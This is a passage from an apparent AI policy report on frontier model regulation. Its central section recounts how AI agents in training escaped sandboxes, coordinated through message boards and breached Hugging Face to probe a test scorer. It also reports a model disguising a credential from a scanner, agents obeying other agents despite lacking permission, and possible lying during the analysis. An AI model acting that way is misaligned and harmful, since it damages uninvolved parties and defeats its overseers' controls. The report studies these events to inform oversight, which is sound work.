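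That measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model with a five-hour horizon at 50 percent therefore completes about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

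In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the time horizon of public models doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the time horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table shows this growth for waits of several lengths, and the number of newer models a developer would release during each wait if it kept to the interval between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

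| Wait for a decision | Growth in time horizon | Newer models released |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (US review period for certain frontier models) | 21% | 0 |
| 3 months | 78% | 1 |
| 180 days (statutory period for a drug decision) | 3.1 times | 2 |
| 10 months | 6.9 times | 4 |

Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours. From that starting point, the best models' horizon would grow to about 14.5 hours during a 30-day review and to 82 hours, or about two working weeks, during a ten-month review. A model delayed by 30 days would still be close to the best available, but one delayed by ten months would be far behind unless the delay had also slowed the development of its successors.

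The same delay used to matter less because time horizons grew more slowly. According to Cotra, they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is about threefold growth in ten months. A review office that takes as long as it did then would now be more than twice as far behind at the end of each review.

These calculations do not depend much on the details of METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. If the doubling time were off by 10 percent in either direction, growth would be 19 to 23 percent in 30 days and a factor of 5.8 to 8.5 in ten months.

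The time horizon of any single model is much less certain. For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. The November update added longer ones, but with a similarly wide interval, a regulator could not use the time horizon to tell whether a version released a month later was 21 percent more capable or no better. The measure is good for following the field over a year, but it is a poor way to decide which update needs a new permit.

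### Task length and risk

METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, using mainly software tasks, most of them harmless. A sevenfold increase in that length therefore doesn't mean a sevenfold increase in danger. The measure covers what a model can do, not whether it would refuse a criminal's request or might act against its developer's wishes.

Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon do not represent equal gains, even in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

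Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's scale with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times Google's figure. The estimates are partly extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios should be treated with caution, but a gap that large suggests that real work is much harder for AI than test tasks are.

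The risk is not necessarily smaller by the same amount, because a hacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed does not need software that works nearly every time, as a hospital does. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A 50 percent time horizon therefore understates what the model can do for such a hacker.

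Whether longer tasks bring new dangers depends on the tasks. If a serious cyberattack takes an expert 60 hours, an increase in the length of task models can complete from 12 hours to 14.5 may change little, while an increase to 82 hours could put the attack within reach. METR's November figures also cover only public models, so they do not measure what a developer's unreleased models can already do.

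## OpenAI's 2026 security incident: harm before release

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, and did not plan to. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems on their own.

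### From training to the breach

The models were working as agents, with each copy using software tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing it. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to limit what they could reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May and June, when the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever worked, including cheating.

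OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents' behavior escalated. On May 8, an agent in training received a task that depended on files it could not open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to get around the block and failed. On May 12, an agent that lacked a different file left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26, agents had used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the security problems in July did not realize its significance.

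In June agents were also taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to measure a model's full capability. On June 26 agents taking the test gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

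The agents were back on the internet by July 8, with a new message board. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them and previously unknown security flaws to enter the company's systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran commands on dozens of servers, obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

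Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They were trying to pass ExploitGym, which contains tasks that may be impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions, but METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

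Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behavior so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it implied that the model had developed its own malicious goals. Some agents recognized that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. A few refused to take part, but others went ahead after another agent on the message board told them to.

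### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began containing it without help from OpenAI. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had found no tampering with its public models or datasets and had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model the system had used.

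OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's network, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to its own incident, which connected the two cases. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, ten days after the breach began.

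In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the technical report, however, the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned OpenAI's own network. OpenAI had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimated that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

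### The pauses

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on July 19 and 20 and blocked new ones. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. By July 25 it had ended all training and use of the research model behind the breach. Four days later it shut down another version it had since identified from the same family.

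OpenAI disclosed the wider slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26, while smaller training runs and tests went ahead. OpenAI slowed down partly because of the breach and partly because it had concluded on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links levels of danger to safeguards.

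OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator access across several clusters, so a response within an hour could have prevented much of the damage.

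These measures did not contain the next model. On September 20 an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service, although OpenAI had meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web. The company had relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring catching it if it did. OpenAI stopped the run and later extended the halt to all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

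That pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described this work in October, and the testing agents' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

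A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews resemble permits for the stages that market-entry approval does not cover, except that OpenAI wrote the rules and makes the decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, at the standard used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

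The pauses delayed OpenAI's research, at what the company called great cost, because work had to wait for engineers to build more secure environments. The delay did not come from a backlog of applications, and extra reviewers would have done little to shorten it. Much of the new monitoring is automatic, and people step in when it raises an alert. It uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use. If alerts arrived faster than staff could investigate them, the 30-minute rule would produce more pauses, unless busy staff began dismissing alerts.

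### What internal use revealed

On July 20, the day before it disclosed its part in the breach, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI reported that limited, monitored use inside the company revealed unwanted behavior that its existing tests had missed.

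In one case, researchers had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only in the company's chat system. The contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

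OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. Because each step can seem harmless by itself, it added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

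A single round of tests before internal use would not have been enough for this model, because it had already passed OpenAI's tests, just as Claude Mythos Preview had passed Anthropic's 24-hour review. OpenAI's limited access resembled the small first phase of a drug trial, but the FDA can end a drug trial, while only OpenAI decided when to stop access and when to restart it.

### METR's earlier argument

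METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had argued in January 2025 that testing models before release was not an adequate way to manage their risks, because a powerful model can harm the public while its developer is still the only one using it. Such testing suits cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the people using them. Before an AI model is released, someone could steal it, or employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

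METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A developer can end the risks of internal use by stopping it, but a thief could still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

The events of 2026 bear out the warning about a model's own actions. Agents began evading restrictions in training and went on to harm another company during tests. They did so to pass an exam, which is a less sinister motive than METR's examples suggest, but it shows that a model can cause this kind of harm without hostile goals. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had also revealed cases in which models accessed real organizations' systems during tests.

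The incident provides indirect evidence about model theft. OpenAI's reports describe no such theft, but the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached stored secrets, so the company's internal defenses were weaker than it had believed. A skilled human intruder might have exploited the same weaknesses. The incident provides no evidence either way about secret misuse by employees, since the staff involved were running authorized tests.

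METR recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. The Hugging Face breach complicates that advice because it happened during just such a test, with safeguards deliberately reduced. Government testers face the same difficulty. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while the UK AI Security Institute was testing its hacking ability. The institute had not told the agents what internet use was allowed, and said this may have contributed. A law requiring more such tests would create more opportunities for accidents unless it also set standards for containing the models. METR's other advice, to invest in internal monitoring and security, seems sounder in hindsight, because OpenAI already had monitors that could have raised the alarm.

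### What a release permit would have covered

A release permit would have come too late to prevent the breach. OpenAI would not have applied for one for the research model, which it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but a regulator would have reviewed the version intended for customers. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The regulator would therefore have judged a much safer system than the one in OpenAI's test environment.

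A regulator with power over release could still inspect a developer's sandboxes and monitoring, as the FDA inspects drug factories, and refuse to approve the next product until they were secure. It might also ask how unreleased models had contributed to that product. METR did not investigate whether the research model would have contributed to later ones, for instance by generating training data. Inspections tied to release would be infrequent, though, and a developer could begin a dangerous test the day after one. They would also put little pressure on a company willing to postpone its next release.

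The FDA's first review, before human trials, is a closer comparison, but it was designed for trials whose participants know the risks and agree to take part. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and did not know it was taking place. Preventing the breach would have required rules that applied before the test and before some of the training. Proposals for a compulsory wait at those stages raise separate problems.

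Testing before release is still useful. METR considers it likely to be necessary because it can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or to learn how to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI ran ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards customers' versions needed. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. Selling such a model without first measuring that ability would expose far more targets than an internal test does, because any customer could choose a target.

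Safeguards against misuse can also block defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A regulator testing a model before release could also measure how often its safeguards block legitimate security work.

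### What outsiders could check

OpenAI decided for itself when a model had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, which work to pause and when it was safe to resume. Fortune (2026) noted that the framework is voluntary. In it, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Some safety experts thought the July breach might show that OpenAI had already passed that point.

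The breach is well corroborated. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, and its investigation found an OpenAI server's name and an outside account the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face also disclosed more than OpenAI at first. In late July it published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement, according to Fortune (2026).

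OpenAI later gave outsiders unusual access. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They estimated that this material covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits it valued at about $400,000.

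However, OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own network, the company's handling of the case and its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced their judgment calls.

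Many of the records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had lied about an attack in which other copies of the same model had taken part. A government agency would have faced the same problem unless it had far more staff or a model it trusted more.

OpenAI claims that its newer monitoring would have caught the agents in time, and it reports a hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on tests that OpenAI ran itself after the event, when it knew what to look for. The September escape also exposed a weakness that its safety case had not covered.

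Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to tell them about incidents, unless they were the victims or found traces themselves. In June its agents turned a German wiki into another message board. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company kept this quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode after outside researchers documented it. In September the evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it. The company is working on a framework for disclosing such incidents, but it will still decide which ones qualify, except where the law requires a report.

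## Laws on frontier AI and models used only inside a company

Several laws now require reports about AI models that a company never releases. A hypothetical example shows how far these laws reach. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million has offices in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Paris. It trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold for the American state laws. From January to June 2027, researchers in all four offices use the model to write code and design experiments for its successor, and nobody outside the company ever gets access to it.

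California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

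The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a federal testing program. Since 2023, China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public.

| Law or bill | What the developer must do about the internal model | When | Can an official forbid its use? |
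|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, if the Act covers internal use | Throughout the model's life | Nobody has to approve it first, but the European Commission can demand changes later |
| California SB 53 | Follow its own published safety framework, summarize the risks of internal use, report incidents | Summaries every three months, incidents within 15 days | No |
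| New York RAISE Act | The same, and file a statement about the company | Statement before developing or operating the model, summaries every three months, incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | File a statement, summarize the risks of internal use, report incidents; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | As in New York | No |
| Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Take part in a testing program and hand over code, data and weights | On request | No, although a developer that refused could not release the model |
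| China's measures on generative AI | Nothing | Assessment and filing apply only to public services | No |

### The three state laws

*California SB 53* (2025, archived by AGORA) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control.

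The framework must explain how the company manages such risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safety measures before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use. The imagined developer would therefore send two summaries about its model. A company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so this model would never need one.

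A company must comply with its framework, so the promises it makes there are legally binding. If a developer had promised to test every model for sabotage before letting staff use it, skipping the test would break the law. But the company can change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could drop the sabotage test on March 1, let staff use the model on March 2, and publish the new framework and its reasons at the end of the month.

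The public would not see the summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required safety protocols before training and barred developers from using or releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It would not have required prior approval either.

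New York copied most of California's wording. The 2026 amendment added the quarterly summaries, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both states let a developer propose a different reasonable schedule, but New York's regulator has to agree to it, while in California the developer only has to give written notice.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also contains the provision that most resembles a permit, which bars large developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. It contains nothing about the model, and the act gives the regulator no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the information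 or the ownership of a model changes, so training a new model does not require a new filing. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $181,000 over six months. The regulator can also write rules requiring more reports, but it cannot suspend a model.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a similar statement every year. From 2028 it also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditors can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of their report. They determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. An audit in 2028 could therefore reveal that a developer had started using a model without running a promised test, but it would come too late to prevent this. If the developer had never promised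 the test, the auditors would have no grounds to object.

### What counts as an incident

All three states also require companies to report critical safety incidents, which they define narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. So does a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

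California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no reports of injuries, and no known damage came close to $1 billion. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the company's long-running model disguised a login credential, but it is debatable whether either case involved deception that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgment first, because it decides whether to file a report.

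If the breach had qualified, the deadlines would have made little difference. OpenAI disclosed its part a day after connecting its agents to the attack, sooner than any of the three states would have required. A report about the agents' first escape to the internet in May could have reached California weeks before the attack. But the leaders who later handled the breach had not realized that the escape mattered, so OpenAI would not have known to report it.

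### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act's duties begin when a product is "placed on the market" or an AI system is "put into service". A company places a product on the market when it first makes it available in the EU for others to distribute or use in the course of business, even for free. It puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its first use, either to a customer or "for own use". In the Act's terms, a system is a model together with the software that makes it usable.

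When the researchers in Paris start working with the model, their employer has arguably put a system into service for its own use. However, the duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the market, and this one has never left the company. Kwon and Casper, following a 2025 paper by Matteo Pistillo, argue that the duties can still apply because of Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that guide interpretation of the Act. Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies normally connect a model to tools and internal software before relying on it, so Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most models in real internal use.

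The same recital also exempts a developer's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The imagined developer would surely cite this passage. A regulator could reply that the model is helping to build the company's next product. The company might answer that the model was not essential, because its researchers could have built the product without it, only more slowly. The first step is also not secure for every company, because it depends on someone using the system in the EU. A developer that used the model only in its American offices would have a much stronger case.

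The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers systems that a company develops and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research. Kwon and Casper read this as protecting work such as training a deliberately flawed model to study its flaws, while using AI to speed up commercial development would not qualify. The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service. They argue that it ends once internal use begins. This is a sensible reading, but the boundary is hard to find in practice. A researcher who asks the model to fix a bug in the morning and studies its mistakes in the afternoon has both used it and tested it. (The Act's exemptions for open models do not matter here, because the developer publishes nothing.)

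If the Act applies, companies that have signed the Code of Practice must assess and reduce serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They must also report serious incidents. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive only a company's general safety framework for an internal model, because the detailed report on each model is due when the model goes on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use legally counts as putting a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

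No EU official has to approve the model before the researchers start, but the European Commission has more power afterwards than the American states do. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a company to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a company that refuses. Withdrawing a model from the market would have little effect if nobody outside the company can use it, so the power to demand that the company reduce its risks would be more useful here. Both articles would apply to the imagined model only if the Act covers internal use.

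### The federal bill

The United States has no federal statute like these. Executive Order 14409 concerns models with strong hacking abilities, but it is not a statute. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Digital Policy Alert's page on the bill lists it as under deliberation.

The bill would create a testing program at the Department of Energy. Anyone who starts a large training run would count as a developer, so the duty to take part could begin well before researchers first used the model. The department could request the code, the training data and the weights. No one could release an advanced system without taking part in the program, but the bill defines release as giving access to someone outside the company.

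The bill's fine of at least $1 million a day applies to refusing to take part as well as to an unlawful release. This makes the bill tougher than Kwon and Casper suggest when they conclude that it has no way to enforce its rules on systems that stay inside a company. If the imagined developer ignored a request for all six months, it would owe at least $181 million. Their stronger point is that the department cannot request materials from a developer it doesn't know about. They also note that the bill covers systems built "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which may or may not include a company's own research.

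The bill does not require approval even for release. The program would test a system and report its risks to the developer, but the system would not have to pass. A developer that cooperated could lawfully release a model with alarming results. The bill also does not specify whether a developer must wait for the tests to finish. If it must, slow testing could create a backlog of releases, though the developer's researchers could keep using the model in the meantime. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including any licensing requirements, so the bill mostly postpones the decision about permits.

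### China's rules for public services

China does have a pre-market check. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people needs a security assessment and must file details of its algorithm with the authorities. This covers most chatbots. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, expects companies to complete the process before a public launch.

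The assessment mostly tests what the service says. Under a technical standard that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, assessors ask at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover risks that include threats to state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. Testing for these is easier than testing whether a model might sabotage research, because an assessor can read an answer and mark it.

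China's generative AI measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A model used only inside a company would need no assessment or filing, whatever it could do. A backlog at the regulator could keep new chatbots from Chinese consumers for months while their developers used the same underlying models to build better models.

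### Three gaps

In a study published in January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws and the federal bill. They examined whether each text covers internal use, how it deals with a system that keeps changing, and what the regulator can find out. They found gaps in all three areas in all four sets of rules. Because they studied the texts and not how companies behave, they could identify where a company could avoid oversight, but not whether any has tried.

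California and New York require a review before a company uses a model "extensively", but neither defines the word, which leaves a gap in scope. Presumably, three researchers trying the model for a week would not count and 300 relying on it every day would, but a company whose staff gradually moved from one to the other could place the line almost anywhere. Illinois passed its law six months after the study and also left the word undefined. Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could apply based on whether the organization relies on the system for important work, which targets the risk well but is hard for outsiders to check. Alternatively, a law could set a threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run the model. That would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model that runs all day and miss a dangerous one that runs for an hour.

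The next gap is that an assessment describes a model at one moment. If the imagined developer assesses its model in January, then keeps training it daily in February and connects it to more of the company's systems, the model may be much more capable by March, even though no single change seemed important enough to report. Staff may also have made several versions for different jobs. Like a medical device maker, the company decides which changes are significant, but no regulator reviewed the original model, and one may never learn of the later versions. The EU Code is somewhat better on paper because it lists events that call for an updated assessment, such as access to new tools or more computing power, but the developer still decides whether a change is material.

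Finally, regulators cannot see internal systems. When a company releases a model, customers, researchers and competitors quickly discover faults. They cannot do this with an internal model unless it gets out, as OpenAI's agents did. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, whereas California receives a summary without the test results behind it. New York's regulator learns from company statements which companies to watch, but not which models they have. Whistleblower protections could help, because employees may be the only people who know that a summary is misleading. California and Illinois have such protections in their AI laws, but New York's act does not. The Illinois audits should also help from 2028, because outside auditors will be able to compare what a company has published with its internal records.

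### The case for reporting

The imagined model would never need a sales permit, but the company would have reporting duties from the model's first day of use. In New York and Illinois, the company would need a statement on file to develop it. Reporting also covers the period in which OpenAI's agents caused harm, and it gives officials a reason to ask questions well before a release.

Reporting creates no queue for developers, because they can keep working whether or not anyone has read their reports. Each state's workload is also predictable: if ten companies sent it quarterly summaries, it would receive 40 a year, however many versions of their models the companies trained. But a state that fell behind in reading them would be supervising models that had already changed.

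The California legislature justified SB 53 partly by a lack of reliable information. It found that the largest developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily but do not report consistently enough to protect the public, and it anticipated that further laws may be necessary. Reporting under SB 53 partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's worry about the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Several years of reports could help regulators learn which tests predict trouble, with much less harm than refusing models on the basis of bad tests. But regulators who receive only summaries will learn slowly, especially if each company measures risk in its own way.

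The serious weakness is that a regulator who reads an alarming report cannot order the company to stop. Suppose the imagined developer disclosed in its March summary that the model had twice tried to disable its monitoring, and that the company had decided to continue. California could pass any incident report to other agencies and seek a penalty if the company had broken its own framework. If the framework allowed the company to continue, the state would have no further power under SB 53. The legislature accepts this in its findings, which state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

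The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 22, 2026, would let the government stop a model without requiring companies to get approval first. It combines reports like those in the state laws with emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would take effect as soon as the company received it. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover versions made by further training, so a company could not escape it by fine-tuning the model. Companies could continue their AI research until they received an order, which fits Biber and Ruhl's category "permitted until prohibited".

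The FRONTIER Act would also give the government better information. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The largest developers would need a licensed outside organization to assess both their internal use and their releases at least every six months. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary. Developers would not have to stop work if there were too few assessors at first, because the duty to hire one begins up to a year after the government licenses the first assessor with room for a client.

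Emergency orders, however, put the burden of proof on the government, whereas in the thalidomide case the drug company bore it. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary basis, but a final order would require a written finding, supported by facts, that the danger was imminent. If only the developer had used the model, the developer would have nearly all of those facts. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and June and let the work continue, and an official reading their reports might well have done the same.

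## The US government's hold on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model by emergency order. Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to stop one on June 12, 2026, nearly six weeks before the bill's date. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its newest model at officials' request. No federal law required approval to release a model in the United States, but both companies waited for the government before offering their models to everyone.

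### Executive Order 14409

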